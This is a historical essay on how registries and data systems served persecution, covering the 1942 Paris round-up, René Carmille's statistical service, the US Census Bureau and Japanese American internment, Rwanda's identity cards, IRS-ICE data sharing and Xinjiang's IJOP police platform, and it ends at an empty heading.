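On 27 September 1940 the German military administration ordered Jews in the occupied zone to register between 3 and 20 October. In Paris they registered at their local police stations. André Tulard, a police official, then designed an index of about 600,000 cards. Fondation Auschwitz (2022) describes it as four indexes in one, with coloured cards sorted by name, address, occupation and nationality. If each person had one card in each part, the index covered about 150,000 people. About 200,000 Jews lived in and around Paris, half of them foreigners.

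The police kept the cards in four orders, by name, street, occupation and nationality, so they could look up a person, round up everyone listed on a street, check who worked in a forbidden trade or pick out the Poles without a sorting machine. But this meant they had to correct several cards each time someone changed address.

The index stayed at police headquarters, where Tulard ran the section for foreigners and Jewish affairs. Late in 1941 Theodor Dannecker, the SS officer responsible for Jewish affairs in Paris, ordered a second one, the "control index". Headquarters staff used it to choose whom to arrest in the July 1942 round-up, according to extracts from a book by the historian Laurent Joly in *Errements administratifs*, a worksheet from the French history teachers' association (APHG). Some accounts wrongly attribute the round-up to Tulard's original index.

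Most of the officials Joly studied were not political militants, Mediapart reports, though some voiced antisemitic feelings. They wanted to win freedom of action from the Germans, and they treated French rules for the persecution as a sign of French sovereignty.

### The arrests of 16 and 17 July 1942

In May 1941 the police sent some 6,500 foreign Jewish men a green ticket summoning them to a "status review". Most went because they trusted the French police, and they were not allowed to leave. By July 1942 the police no longer relied on people answering a summons.

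Headquarters staff pulled 27,400 cards for the July operation. In their hurry they failed to notice that the cards of men interned since May 1941 didn't record their internment, so 2,500 cards were for people already under arrest. The cards also listed about 10,000 children under 15, roughly 80 percent of them French, according to another extract from Joly's book, APHG's *Une meurtrière mise en œuvre*. The remaining cards and the children add up to about 35,000 people, the number of targets Joly gives in CNRS News' *The Vel d'Hiv Roundup* (2022).

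At 4 a.m. on 16 July 1942, 4,500 policemen set out, according to Mémorial de la Shoah's *Commemoration of the Vel D'Hiv roundup of 16 and 17 July 1942*. By the end of the next day they had arrested 12,884 people, 4,115 of them children. They held the families in a sports arena, the Vélodrome d'Hiver. Within two months the Germans had deported nearly all of those arrested, and about 100 survived.

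Nearly two-thirds of the people on the lists escaped arrest that week. Some had heard rumours of a raid. An older count of 13,152 arrests includes 5,919 women but only about 3,100 men. Earlier raids had taken only men, so some husbands were already in camps, and others had probably hidden without their families because they expected the police to take only men again.

The police also behaved differently from one district to another. They arrested 27 percent of the foreign Jews on their lists in the centre of Paris, 36 percent in the outer districts and 42 percent in the suburbs. In the central 3rd arrondissement, Joly (2021) counted 770 arrests from 2,675 cards. The cards all came from the same index, so its quality is unlikely to explain the differences. Joly found that some officers let people go and others were overzealous, and he thinks this explains part of the variation. It may also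 have been easier to disappear in the crowded centre than in a suburb.

The cards gave an address, but buildings did not display their tenants' names, so a policeman had to ask the concierge which door was the right one. Concierges handed out the post and collected the rent, which had fallen due on 15 July, so they knew who was at home. Some told the police that a family had left, while others urged them to search again. The historian Adam Rayski thought that Jews' own efforts to survive would have been less successful if France had been mostly anti-Jewish.

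The orders left some room for choice. Instructions of 12 July allowed children to stay behind if a relative not liable to arrest remained in the home. The circular sent to police commissioners the next day left out this exception, but several commissioners still released children to relatives, probably with their superiors' agreement.

Local police stations kept the cards of people who were absent when police came for them on 16 July, and special teams went back to their homes for several weeks, according to RAAR's *Rafle du Vel’ d’Hiv’*. These visits and other follow-up arrests caught another 1,200 people by the end of August.

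Joly reconstructed much of this from about 4,000 post-war files on policemen accused of collaboration, and found 150 that concerned the round-up. The policemen's own statements are the weakest evidence that they were kind, because they were defending their careers. Testimony from victims and concierges provides a check on their claims, and was often damning.

Most of the papers on the planning are lost. In 1991 the lawyer and historian Serge Klarsfeld announced that he had found the wartime "Jewish file", and historians disputed whether it was authentic. A government commission under the historian René Rémond traced the history of the registration. Its report, *Le "Fichier juif"* (Rémond, 1996), recommended giving the file to the National Archives. *Le fichier juif* (Grand, 1999) was a long reply to the commission, and the historian Jean-Pierre Azéma, a member of the commission, answered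 it in *Le "Fichier Juif"* (2000).

### Carmille's secret army

Carmille was an artillery officer turned army comptroller who had promoted punch cards in the French army and visited Dehomag before the war. In 1934 he proposed giving every boy a twelve-digit number at birth, to make conscripts easier to call up. *Justice pour René Carmille* (Lévy, 2020) is the fullest recent defence of him. It appeared in the alumni magazine of the École polytechnique, the engineering school that Lévy and Carmille both attended.

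The armistice limited France to an army of 100,000 men. In August 1940 Carmille suggested turning the recruiting offices into a civilian body that would maintain a punch-card register of the population. The government created this body, the Demography Service, in November. In October 1941 it merged the service with the older statistical office to form the National Statistical Service, with Carmille as director. d’Angio-Barros (2015), in *Les archives de la statistique des ministères économiques et financiers*, also traces the Demography Service to the recruiting offices.

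The service's hidden purpose was to prepare an army that could fight the Germans again. Secret letters between generals in 1940 approved the plan, and one of Carmille's subordinates buried copies. The purpose was poorly concealed, and on 25 December 1940 a collaborationist newspaper, *L'Œuvre*, reported that the service was mainly a disguised recruitment file.

Carmille's staff put 2.5 million demobilised soldiers on punch cards. To update the addresses, they surveyed the occupations of working-age people in the unoccupied zone in July 1941. By the summer of 1942 they had matched the two sets of records and could prepare to mobilise 250,000 men. The Germans occupied the south that November. In December Carmille showed Pétain round one of his offices and told him France could still assemble parts of several divisions, but Pétain did nothing. Carmille then had the mobilisation files destroyed.

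He also worked for the resistance. He sent British intelligence the design of Vichy's new identity card, and his service used death notices to supply cards to resisters, German deserters and Jews. The Gestapo arrested him on 3 February 1944 with his chief of staff, Raymond Jaouen. They tortured Carmille and put both men on a train to Dachau that July. Jaouen suffocated on the way, and Carmille died of typhus in the camp on 25 January 1945.

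### Question 11 and the census of Jews

Question 11 of the 1941 survey was "Are you of Jewish race?" Lévy calls it a decoy. Carmille needed the birth records held by the courts to give everyone a number, so he needed the help of the justice minister, who was preparing a new anti-Jewish law. Lévy says Carmille accepted the question to gain the minister's trust, but other defenders of Carmille say he tried to keep it out and failed. Nobody has found any tabulation of the answers. According to Lévy, the question was used only to excuse some young men who had declared themselves Jewish from Vichy's compulsory youth camps.

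In June 1941 Vichy ordered a separate census of Jews, who had to submit written declarations to their local prefecture. Carmille promised Xavier Vallat, the head of Vichy's Commissariat-General for Jewish Affairs, that his machines would process the returns. About 110,000 forms went to his offices in Limoges and Clermont-Ferrand. When Carmille was arrested almost three years later, his staff had produced only an unfinished table counting Jews by sex, department, nationality and occupation, with no names. Lévy says that Carmille deliberately caused the delay through spoken instructions.

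### How much the delay mattered

Edwin Black attributes much of the difference in Jewish survival rates between France and the Netherlands to Carmille's sabotage, and popular accounts say Carmille saved tens of thousands of Jews. As Bernstein objected, this explanation leaves out France's division into two zones, its geography and the other causes historians have considered.

The dates and places are a bigger problem for Black's account. Jews in Paris had finished registering before Carmille's service existed, and his survey never covered the occupied zone. The police arrested 12,884 people there using cards that his machines had not processed. In the unoccupied zone, where his offices held the returns, a later round-up still caught 5,000 to 6,000 people. The prefectures had collected the declarations themselves, so slow card punching in Limoges did not stop them from learning which Jews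 lived in their area. The delay may have left the Germans without a national list when they occupied the south, but nobody has shown how many people this saved.

Seltzer and Anderson reach nearly the opposite judgment about Carmille. They cite the Rémond report and name him and Henri Bunle, who headed the older statistical office, among officials who used the occupation to propose large new data collections that exposed vulnerable people to further risk. In March and April 1941, Bunle wrote to the Interior Ministry and the Commissariat for Jewish Affairs, proposing that his office centralise the information on Jews, but they declined. He later explained that his machines had been idle because the government had cancelled the 1941 census.

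Carmille's motives were evidently different, but Seltzer and Anderson's charge concerns the risk his projects created, whatever his motives. The soldiers' register needed current addresses, and from March 1942 a law drafted jointly by the police and Carmille's statisticians required everyone to report each move. His service recorded about 4.4 million people who moved that year. Azéma, Raymond Lévy-Bruhl and Béatrice Touchelay, who examined the statistical service's wartime history for its successor, INSEE, judged this law one of the regime's most effective means of repression. Carmille's staff also helped to design and issue Vichy's identity card. Jews in the Paris area were among the first to receive it, in August 1943, and their cards were embossed with the word "Juif".

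In Algeria, then under French rule, Carmille's service put Jews into a separate category. A 1941 scheme reserved a first digit of 5 or 6 in its thirteen-digit identification numbers for Algerian Jews, whom Vichy had stripped of citizenship. The service used these codes only in Algeria. After the Allied landings in November 1942, the French army there used the punch cards to call up men quickly and put Jews in separate labour units under harsh discipline. Lévy acknowledges that this mobilisation was discriminatory. Carmille had built the register to mobilise men, and it did so for a French army fighting Germany, but it also made Jews easier to segregate.

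Carmille's secret army, resistance work and death are well documented, as are Question 11, his promise to Vallat and the failure to finish the count. Broche (2020), in *Le contrôleur général Carmille, la statistique au service de la Résistance*, credits him with protecting many French people as well as preparing for a return to war. It is an inference that he meant the promise as a trick and ordered the delay, but there is a good argument for it. His staff had processed 2.5 million soldiers' records by the summer of 1942, yet had not finished 110,000 forms by February 1944.

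But the two jobs were not equally easy. Many of the Jews who registered were born abroad or in Alsace, which Germany had annexed, so they had no identification number to match. The service was also months late with the new identity cards, partly because its staff stopped to correct faulty forms. The offices in Montpellier, Marseille and Toulouse reported about 15,000 of these between them. Since careful work could delay the identity cards, slowness alone doesn't prove that Carmille's staff sabotaged the count.

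### Refusal and sabotage

Jan van den Oever, an Amsterdam policeman, openly refused his order to fetch Jewish residents, so his superiors could dismiss him and send somebody else. Sabotage means pretending to comply while secretly defeating the order. If Lévy is right, Carmille did this to Vallat, and it had one clear advantage over refusal. If Carmille had declined the census of Jews, Vallat could have turned to Bunle, a rival who had machines and had already volunteered. By promising to do the work, Carmille kept the forms away from Bunle.

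Carmille had to keep his post to sabotage the count, but while he held it he kept extending a system that the police found useful. He could not control who would run it after him. When the Gestapo arrested him, Bunle became acting director.

A refusal usually leaves evidence, such as a letter, a dismissal or a row with a superior. A careful saboteur avoids leaving evidence because it could get him killed. If he succeeds, his office's files will contain promises, technical problems and late work, as would those of a willing but badly organised office. After a liberation, officials who cooperated have a strong reason to claim they secretly obstructed, and those who really did may be dead. Carmille's arrest is strong evidence that he opposed the Germans, but it does not show what he told the clerks in Limoges.

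The Paris police cards are as hard to interpret as the Amsterdam files. After the July round-up, some came back with "unknown at this address" written on them in pencil. One was for a man the police had arrested fourteen months earlier, so the note does not always mean that a family had fled or that someone had lied to protect them.

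## Census data and identity cards in the United States and Rwanda

The Paris police used cards that listed names and addresses. When the American army began removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1942, the law still required the Census Bureau to keep individual answers secret, so the Bureau supplied counts instead of names and addresses. In Rwanda, by contrast, local offices recorded each resident's name and ethnicity together, and residents carried identity cards that stated their ethnicity.

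### The Census Bureau after Pearl Harbor

The 1940 census recorded everyone's race, with "Japanese" as one of the categories. Seltzer and Anderson report that on 9 December 1941, two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Census Bureau issued the first of several special releases on people of Japanese ancestry. In January 1942 it gave the military authorities on the West Coast counts by census tract, an area of a few thousand people. It also helped them by providing block maps and posting Calvert Dedrick to San Francisco. Dedrick and the Bureau's director, J. C. Capt, also backed a proposal for a national population register, but it failed.

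The army cleared the coast district by district, posting notices that ordered everyone of Japanese ancestry to leave. Suppose an officer has a map of six blocks with counts of 0, 0, 62, 48, 30 and 0 residents of Japanese ancestry. He can post notices on the three blocks where these roughly 140 people live, order four forty-seat buses and reserve 140 places in a camp. If only 131 people report, about nine are missing. He can't identify them from the map, and some may have moved since the April 1940 census.

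Kenneth Prewitt, who directed the Bureau from 1998 to 2001, similarly said in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* that the counts identified nobody but showed officers which blocks to go to. The counts probably made the operation quicker, but the army might have managed without them.

### The release of names

The officer would need individual records to find the nine missing people. The 1929 census law allowed only sworn census employees to see these records and forbade using people's answers against them. In *Discussion*, a 2006 comment on a Bureau official's article, Anderson and Seltzer trace how this protection ended.

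The FBI had repeatedly asked the Census Bureau for records of people under investigation, and the Census Bureau had refused. In late 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence therefore proposed changing the law. William Lane Austin, then director of the Census Bureau, opposed the change. The government dropped it early in 1940 because it would have discouraged people from answering the census and was risky in an election year.

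Capt took over in early 1941, after Austin's forced retirement, and within days was working to give the intelligence agencies access to census data. A bill to allow this passed the Senate but stalled in the House. Four days after Pearl Harbor, he proposed an executive order instead. When that failed, he had an amendment added to the Second War Powers Act, which became law in late March 1942. The *New York Times* reported that officials wanted the data for "mopping up" people who had eluded the evacuation.

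On 21 March, before the law changed, Capt telegraphed Dedrick to use any available information as the war effort required, without being "hampered by old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices". He added that the Bureau should get public recognition for its work. Dedrick was following instructions, but Capt had sought the new powers himself. Government officials also disagreed about whether the removal was necessary. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, thought nobody had made the security case for it.

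For decades the Bureau denied releasing any individual records of Japanese Americans. Scientific American's *Confirmed* reports that in 2007 the same two researchers presented documents showing that it had. On 4 August 1943 Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area, and the Bureau supplied them within seven days. The Secret Service, part of the Treasury, cited a threat to President Roosevelt. Seventeen months before the request, a Japanese American on a train to an internment camp had allegedly said that somebody should have the "guts" to kill Roosevelt. The man had since been in hospital with schizophrenia.

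The list gave people's employers, which ranged from the Library of Congress to the Japanese imperial army, according to The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say*. The last person named in one section was a young man who worked for the Census Bureau. The researchers could not tell whether the Secret Service had put anyone on the list under surveillance.

This disclosure was legal and concerned a city across the country from the main removals, so it doesn't show that the army used names from the census in 1942. Seltzer thought the Bureau's quick reply suggested a well-established practice, but officials might also have hurried a single request about the president's safety.

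A year before the discovery, Habermann defended the Bureau in *Rejoinder*, reporting that its researchers had found no evidence of an unlawful disclosure in 1942. The 1943 list doesn't contradict him. Prewitt, who had apologised in 2000 for the release of neighbourhood data, called the new evidence convincing. Another Bureau official, Christa Jones, stressed that the law had since changed greatly.

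Charles Louis Kincannon, who directed the Bureau from 2002 to 2008, objected to the suggestion that officials might have deliberately hidden the evidence. In *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer* (2009), he pointed to two lists of the Bureau's war work in its archived records, dated December 1942. He said the lists included disclosures of microdata on people and businesses, but he did not identify the people whose records were disclosed. The lists are a reasonable answer to the charge of a cover-up, but they also suggest that the Bureau was releasing individual records before the Secret Service's request.

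### Registration and identity cards in Rwanda

"Hutu" and "Tutsi" were fairly loose categories until the colonial register helped to fix them. Belgian officials favoured the Tutsi at the time, on pseudoscientific racial grounds. In 1959 they switched their support to the Hutu and used the same register and identity cards for the opposite policy. The Rwandan government kept both after independence in 1962.

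Each commune, the local unit of government, kept its own register. According to Seltzer and Anderson, its office compiled monthly population figures by ethnicity. It also listed individual births, deaths, marriages and moves every month, and once a year it listed the whole population, again by ethnicity. The reports and lists went to the prefecture and to the capital, Kigali. The central government therefore received both counts and names through routine paperwork, whereas the German police in the Netherlands had to demand special lists.

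Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militiamen and civilians in Rwanda killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. At roadblocks they demanded identity cards and killed people whose cards classed them as Tutsi. Like the Dutch card marked with a "J", the Rwandan card showed which group its holder belonged to, so the killers didn't need a list and could identify even people who had left home to escape a search.

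The role of the registers is less clear than that of the cards. Seltzer and Anderson conclude that organisers used information from the registers to plan and assist the killing, but they wrote in 2001 that nobody had yet worked out its role in detail. Their account does not establish which lists the killers used, in which communes, or how many victims they found that way. Where killers and victims were neighbours, the killers may have learned little from a list. Counts could still have helped organisers decide where to send men, and the cards were most useful against people far from home.

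The American census had machines, trained statisticians and a confidentiality law, while Rwanda's communes worked on paper. But the Rwandan records were better for finding people because they were up to date and listed each person's name and ethnicity. The outcome was far worse in Rwanda more because of the organisers' aims than because of the records. They wanted to kill Tutsi, whereas the United States government wanted to confine Japanese Americans.

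### Five safeguards

Seltzer and Anderson propose five kinds of safeguard against such misuse. They don't expect any safeguard to be absolute, but each can make misuse more expensive or politically difficult. A government may still persecute people without the data, though probably less efficiently, so that some escape.

The surest safeguard is not to record who belongs to a vulnerable group. Rwanda is the clearest case, because men at a roadblock would have had to guess a stranger's ethnicity if the identity card had not stated it. Without the race question, the US Census Bureau could still have counted people born in Japan, but it would have missed the American-born majority of those the army removed. But governments need such data to detect and correct discrimination, and some minority organisations campaign for more of it. Statisticians also can't always predict which answers will become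 dangerous, since persecutors have sometimes singled out city dwellers or educated people. Habermann accepts that not collecting the data may sometimes be best, and he wants the public to discuss possible misuse before the Bureau adds a question.

Technical safeguards make data less precise. A statistical office can question only a sample of people, swap answers between records or introduce small errors. Randomly moving a few people between neighbouring blocks would have made the army's maps less reliable, but it would hardly have changed a district's total, which is the figure an officer needs to order buses. The office also keeps the accurate returns, so these methods can't stop a director who wants to hand them over. They can also cause problems for ordinary users. Anderson (2022) notes in *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses* that the Bureau's new methods for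 the 2020 census produced anomalous results and delayed their release. A register used to issue identity cards can't include deliberate errors, because it has to be right about each person.

Control of the data can also be divided, but this protects people only if some of those who share control are willing to withhold the data. One survey organisation kept the file linking names to answers in a foreign country, where domestic courts could not order its release. The Dutch now deliberately keep their population register decentralised. But Dutch municipalities also held their own registers in 1942, and they supplied the lists. Rwanda's register was based in local offices too, and they sent copies to the capital.

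In 2003 the Census Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security counts of Arab Americans by postcode area. When this became public in 2004, critics compared it with the Bureau's conduct in 1942. The department said the figures would help it choose languages for airport signs, an explanation that Anderson and Seltzer consider absurd. As a safeguard, the Bureau began requiring senior staff to approve sensitive requests and those from law enforcement, but it soon abandoned the rule. Habermann explains that the Bureau had no authority to refuse requests because they were sensitive, and could find no defensible criteria for doing so. He also doubted that a statistical agency should decide who gets data that do not identify individuals.

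Prewitt, in *Statistics in the National Interest* (2006), similarly argues that politicians should be the ones to prevent harm to groups, because a statistical agency that tested its publications for such harm would publish less and less. Anderson and Seltzer reply that using small-area counts to target an ethnic group turns statistics into surveillance, unlike ordinary policies that benefit some people more than others. Their distinction is sound, but it leaves the Bureau to judge what a customer intends. The Bureau later adopted a policy of publishing who had received special tabulations and on what subject. This exposes questionable requests to criticism, but only after the customer has the figures.

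In the United States, the confidentiality law gave the Census Bureau grounds to turn away the FBI before the war, but it did not cover block counts, and Congress suspended it in a crisis. Even before the suspension, the law's protection depended on the director, Capt. In January 1942 he told an advisory committee that if the defence authorities wanted the names of missing Japanese Americans, he would give them further means of checking individuals. In Rwanda in 1994, national and local authorities helped to organise the killing, so few officials would have been willing to enforce a confidentiality law.

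Professional ethics may matter most when legal protections fail. Seltzer and Anderson hope that published codes will remind statisticians of their duties and give them something to rally around. Austin and Capt ran the same bureau under the same law but responded in opposite ways, which suggests that a director's principles can matter. However, Austin also had practical reasons to protect the census and had not faced an attack on the country, and his resistance ended when he left the post.

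### Tax records and immigration enforcement

A current dispute in the United States concerns the purposes for which one agency may legally use another's records. Tax law allows the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to disclose some information for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. A request must include the taxpayer's name and address, and the information may go only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation or a related proceeding. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to share information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) under this provision. *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the resulting cases.

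ICE asked the IRS for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS compared ICE's file with its own records by computer, mostly by matching names and taxpayer numbers. For these matches, it checked only that ICE's address field contained a five- or nine-digit number where the postcode should be. It disclosed 47,289 addresses to a single ICE employee, about 90 percent of them through such matches. The IRS later admitted that some of ICE's entries lacked a street name or read "Unknown Address". It estimated that fewer than 5 percent of the people whose addresses it disclosed had potentially incomplete or insufficient entries.

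The government argued that an official can be "personally and directly" engaged in an investigation that begins with a broad look at agency data. The IRS also said that the Center for Taxpayer Rights, which sued, had not shown direct harm to its core work, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error* (2026). The challengers replied that ICE could not have named the people engaged in so many separate investigations, and that the law does not allow the IRS to send addresses to a liaison who passes them on.

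In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to block the agreement itself. It found that the law allows the IRS to disclose addresses in response to a valid request and does not forbid large-scale requests. But on 8 September it upheld an order against the procedure the IRS had used, which it found likely unlawful. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review", according to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. She told the government that its complaint about the effect on law enforcement was a matter for Congress.

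Unlike in 1942, Congress had not changed the law, and the dispute is over whether the agencies met the existing law's conditions. The IRS had already disclosed the addresses before the court order against the procedure, so in February 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts barred ICE and its parent department from viewing or using them. The government appealed, and the appeals court in Boston scheduled oral argument for 7 October 2026.

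## Software-made detention lists in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, a region in north-west China, police software has drawn up detention lists itself, whereas the IRS searched its records for ICE using a list that ICE had drawn up. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. The Chinese government stepped up its repression of them in late 2016, and credible estimates put the number held in "political education" camps at up to one million.

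The software, called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), combines records about Xinjiang's residents, picks out people who meet certain criteria and sends officials to investigate them. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) analyses the mobile app that officials use to communicate with the platform. *China Cables* (2019), an investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, is based on leaked Communist Party documents, including bulletins about the lists.

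Human Rights Watch obtained the app in early 2018 and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it. The researchers had no password, so they never logged in or saw real people's data, and they inferred what some screens looked like from the source code. They also could not examine the central system that picks people out.

### What the platform collects and flags

Officials enter much of the information into the app by hand, including details such as a person's height, blood type and political affiliation. They collect these details during home visits, on the street and in the camps. Other records come from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters and parcel deliveries. Some checkpoints have "data doors" that secretly read identifying numbers from people's phones. The platform links a person's records through their national identity card number, much as the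 Dutch linked each identity card to a card in the population register.

The source code lists 36 "person types" for special attention. Some concern religion, such as unofficial imams and people who went on pilgrimage to Mecca without permission. Others include people who have stopped using a smartphone, and people who avoid their neighbours and seldom use their front door. A resident can even fall into one of the types because the data officials collected at the home lacks an electricity meter number.

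The platform also flags people because of their relatives. Officers receive instructions to investigate relatives of people who have moved, gone abroad or started using a new phone number. A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin said an official rang her mother and accused her of lying about how long she had been using her number. Her mother was frightened and bought a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days later the authorities detained mother and son for buying the SIM card and using it to call Aylin, who was studying abroad.

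Much of the platform appeared to work by simple "if a, then b" rules, although the authorities had advertised something more sophisticated. The leaked bulletins contain lists that such rules could produce. In *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command, a regional party body that ran the crackdown, reported at least 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account three or more times with the same identity card. *Bulletin No. 2* (2017) reported 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas.

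### The task sent to an officer

Since July 2016, petrol stations in Xinjiang have had equipment that reads number plates, and drivers must swipe their identity cards before they can fill up. If a man has borrowed his brother's car, the platform detects that he is not its registered owner and sends an alert to an officer's phone.

The officer has to find out why and choose a reason from a menu of "borrowed", "bought/sold", "rental", "hired" and "other". He then reports whether the incident is suspicious and needs further investigation. For unusual electricity use, the menu includes renovation, new appliances and farming, as well as tools with no reasonable domestic use.

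For a person labelled "problematic", the officer also records vehicles, bank accounts, family members and any use of 51 listed internet tools, including WhatsApp. Most of these are foreign messaging tools or virtual private networks (VPNs), which can get round internet censorship. According to Human Rights Watch, using them is not a crime for individuals under Chinese law, although the authorities have fined at least one VPN user for visiting foreign websites. Several people nevertheless told its researchers that the police had detained them or their relatives for having such software.

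The platform can send an instruction when checkpoint equipment recognises a person. The source code contains three possible actions: collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately.

### One week in June 2017

The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers 19 to 25 June in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. During that week the platform sent local governments the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". The authorities criminally detained 706 of them, sent 15,683 to "education and training", the official term for the camps, and put 2,096 under surveillance. They listed another 5,508 as "temporarily unable to be detained".

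| Prefecture | Flagged | Criminally detained | Sent to camps | Temporarily unable to be detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | none listed | 11,165 | 4,156 |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 542 | 2,475 | 237 |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 85 | 737 | 825 |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 79 | 1,306 | 290 |
| Total as stated | 24,412 | 706 | 15,683 | 5,508 |

The published English translation contains some errors. The figures for the four prefectures add up to 24,612 people, 200 more than the stated total, while those for the four outcomes add up to only 23,993. The breakdown of people under surveillance doesn't match its total either. The translation also lists Kashgar twice in the figures for people who could not be detained, and the second figure, 825, presumably belongs to Kizilsu. These discrepancies are too small to change the overall picture.

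Only some of the 5,508 were people the police had failed to find. The bulletin mentions residents who had moved away or died, phones registered under false names, and people using somebody else's papers. It also mentions public officials and university students, who were "difficult to handle". Even with so much data, the police had some of the same trouble with outdated records that the Paris police had faced earlier.

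According to the bulletin's figures, the authorities detained or interned about two-thirds of the people the system flagged, or almost nine in ten excluding those they could not detain. These figures support a weaker claim than that of The Irish Times' *China Cables*, which concluded that the authorities had judged almost everyone flagged to be worthy of detention or internment.

The four outcomes did not include being cleared. In Kashgar, the people sent to camps, put under surveillance or listed as undetainable add up to exactly the 16,354 flagged, so if the figures are right, officials there cleared no one that week.

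The bulletin gives only totals, but a later leak contained individual cases. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) describes the leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu. The platform apparently flagged them, and officials then evaluated them and sent them to camps.

### The officials' discretion

An officer who wanted to protect the man in the borrowed car could choose "borrowed" and report nothing suspicious. At the next level, the bulletin told prefectures to choose between criminal detention, the camps, interrogation and surveillance, based on the number and seriousness of the "tags" the platform had attached to a person. Public officials with no problem could settle the matter with their employer and write a guarantee, an option the bulletin did not offer ordinary residents.

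Detention rates differed greatly between prefectures. Of the flagged people who could be detained, Hotan detained or interned 99 percent, and Kizilsu fewer than half. As with the Paris arrests of 1942, this suggests that local officials influenced the outcome. But the platform may also have flagged people in Hotan for more serious reasons, and the totals are not enough to separate the two explanations.

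The bulletin's instructions set no quota of detentions, but they criticise officials for mediocre work and call people who are hard to check "risks within risks". In February 2017 Chen Quanguo, the party secretary of Xinjiang, had ordered officials to "round up everyone who should be rounded up", according to The China Project's *Rare leaked documents detail China’s abuse of Muslims in Xinjiang* (2019). This order had no upper limit, so officials could never safely stop detaining people.

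The app helped superiors supervise this work by recording an officer's location when he submitted information, showing his supervisor which tasks he had completed, and scoring his progress with them. Human Rights Watch does not report that the score rose with the number of people he called suspicious. However, the campaign also targeted officials whom the party thought disloyal, especially those from ethnic minorities. In 2017 the party opened 12,000 investigations into members in Xinjiang for "violations" in the fight against separatism and extremism, according to The Conversation's *Leaked documents on Uighur detention camps in China*.

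### Wang Yongzhi

The best-known case is Wang Yongzhi, the party secretary of Yarkand, a county in Kashgar prefecture. His case became public through the Xinjiang Papers, more than 400 pages of internal documents that the *New York Times* published in November 2019. An anonymous member of the Chinese political establishment leaked them, according to Axios' *Leaked files show how mass detention of Uighurs was organized* (2019).

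Wang at first carried out the policy energetically. He built two large detention facilities, one the size of 50 basketball courts, and doubled spending on items such as checkpoints. He then quietly released more than 7,000 of Yarkand's 20,000 detainees, according to Quartz's *China sees online tributes to official who freed Uyghurs in Xinjiang*.

The party removed him from his post in 2017 and investigated him for disobeying orders. It sent officials across the region reports accusing him of corruption, along with his signed confession. One document charged that he had refused "to round up everyone who should be rounded up". He was later prosecuted, and his whereabouts have been unknown since 2017, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A triumph of truth about China’s detention camps*.

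In the confession, partly reported in an AFP article carried by NDTV, Wang said he had feared that mass detention would "knowingly fan conflict and deepen resentment". He also worried about missing his economic growth targets, which affected his chances of promotion. The Monitor's editorial instead describes a change of heart, and reports that he told others Muslims could read the Quran. The party probably coerced the confession, so it is weak evidence of his motives. It is better evidence that he released detainees, because the party had no obvious reason to invent that.

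Wang's conduct was closer to sabotage than to refusal, since he quietly released people while holding the post that required him to detain them. He freed far more people this way than one policeman could have by openly refusing. But "subjected to political education" was one of the platform's 36 person types, so a released detainee could remain under suspicion because of the detention.

The authorities arrested another Yarkand official, the Uyghur county chief Ahat Sayit, in 2017 and later sentenced him to 20 years in prison for being "two-faced", according to Radio Free Asia's *Former Uyghur official confirmed serving jail sentence for ‘two-faced’ actions*. During a violent incident in 2014, he had appealed to soldiers not to shoot two Uyghur officials.

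### The Chinese government's account and the UN assessment

The Chinese government first denied that the camps existed and later described them as vocational schools that reduced the appeal of extremism. It presents surveillance as a way to fight terrorism, and the authorities claim their systems target terrorists "with precision". Xinjiang has had serious attacks, including a 2014 market bombing in its capital, Urumqi. In March 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in the region since 2014.

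The leaked bulletin makes the claim of precision hard to believe. In one week, officials in only part of Xinjiang sent more people to camps than the government said it had arrested as terrorists in five years. Human Rights Watch also found the word "terrorism" on only one of the app's feedback pages, and many of the flagged behaviours have no clear link to violence.

In September 2018 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked for unrestricted access to all regions of China. Three years later she had no progress to report, according to ISHR's *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*, so her office based its assessment on the information available. That assessment, OHCHR (2022), found "serious human rights violations" in the government's campaigns against terrorism and extremism. It also said the restrictions had a discriminatory element because they often affected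 Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim communities, according to Radio Free Asia's *UN human rights chief issues damning report on Chinese abuses in Xinjiang*. Amnesty International's *Accountability needed for crimes against humanity in Xinjiang* (2022) goes further and calls the abuses crimes against humanity.

The app and the bulletins date from 2017, so they are not evidence of how the platform works today. Police elsewhere in China are still developing their own software. The Shanghai Public Security Bureau's *智慧刑侦实战应用系统(2026年升级改造)* is a planning document for a 2026 upgrade to a "smart criminal investigation" system. Its introduction lists police priorities ranging from online fraud to separatism, but this does not show that the Shanghai system proposes suspects as the Xinjiang platform did.

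### Differences from 1941

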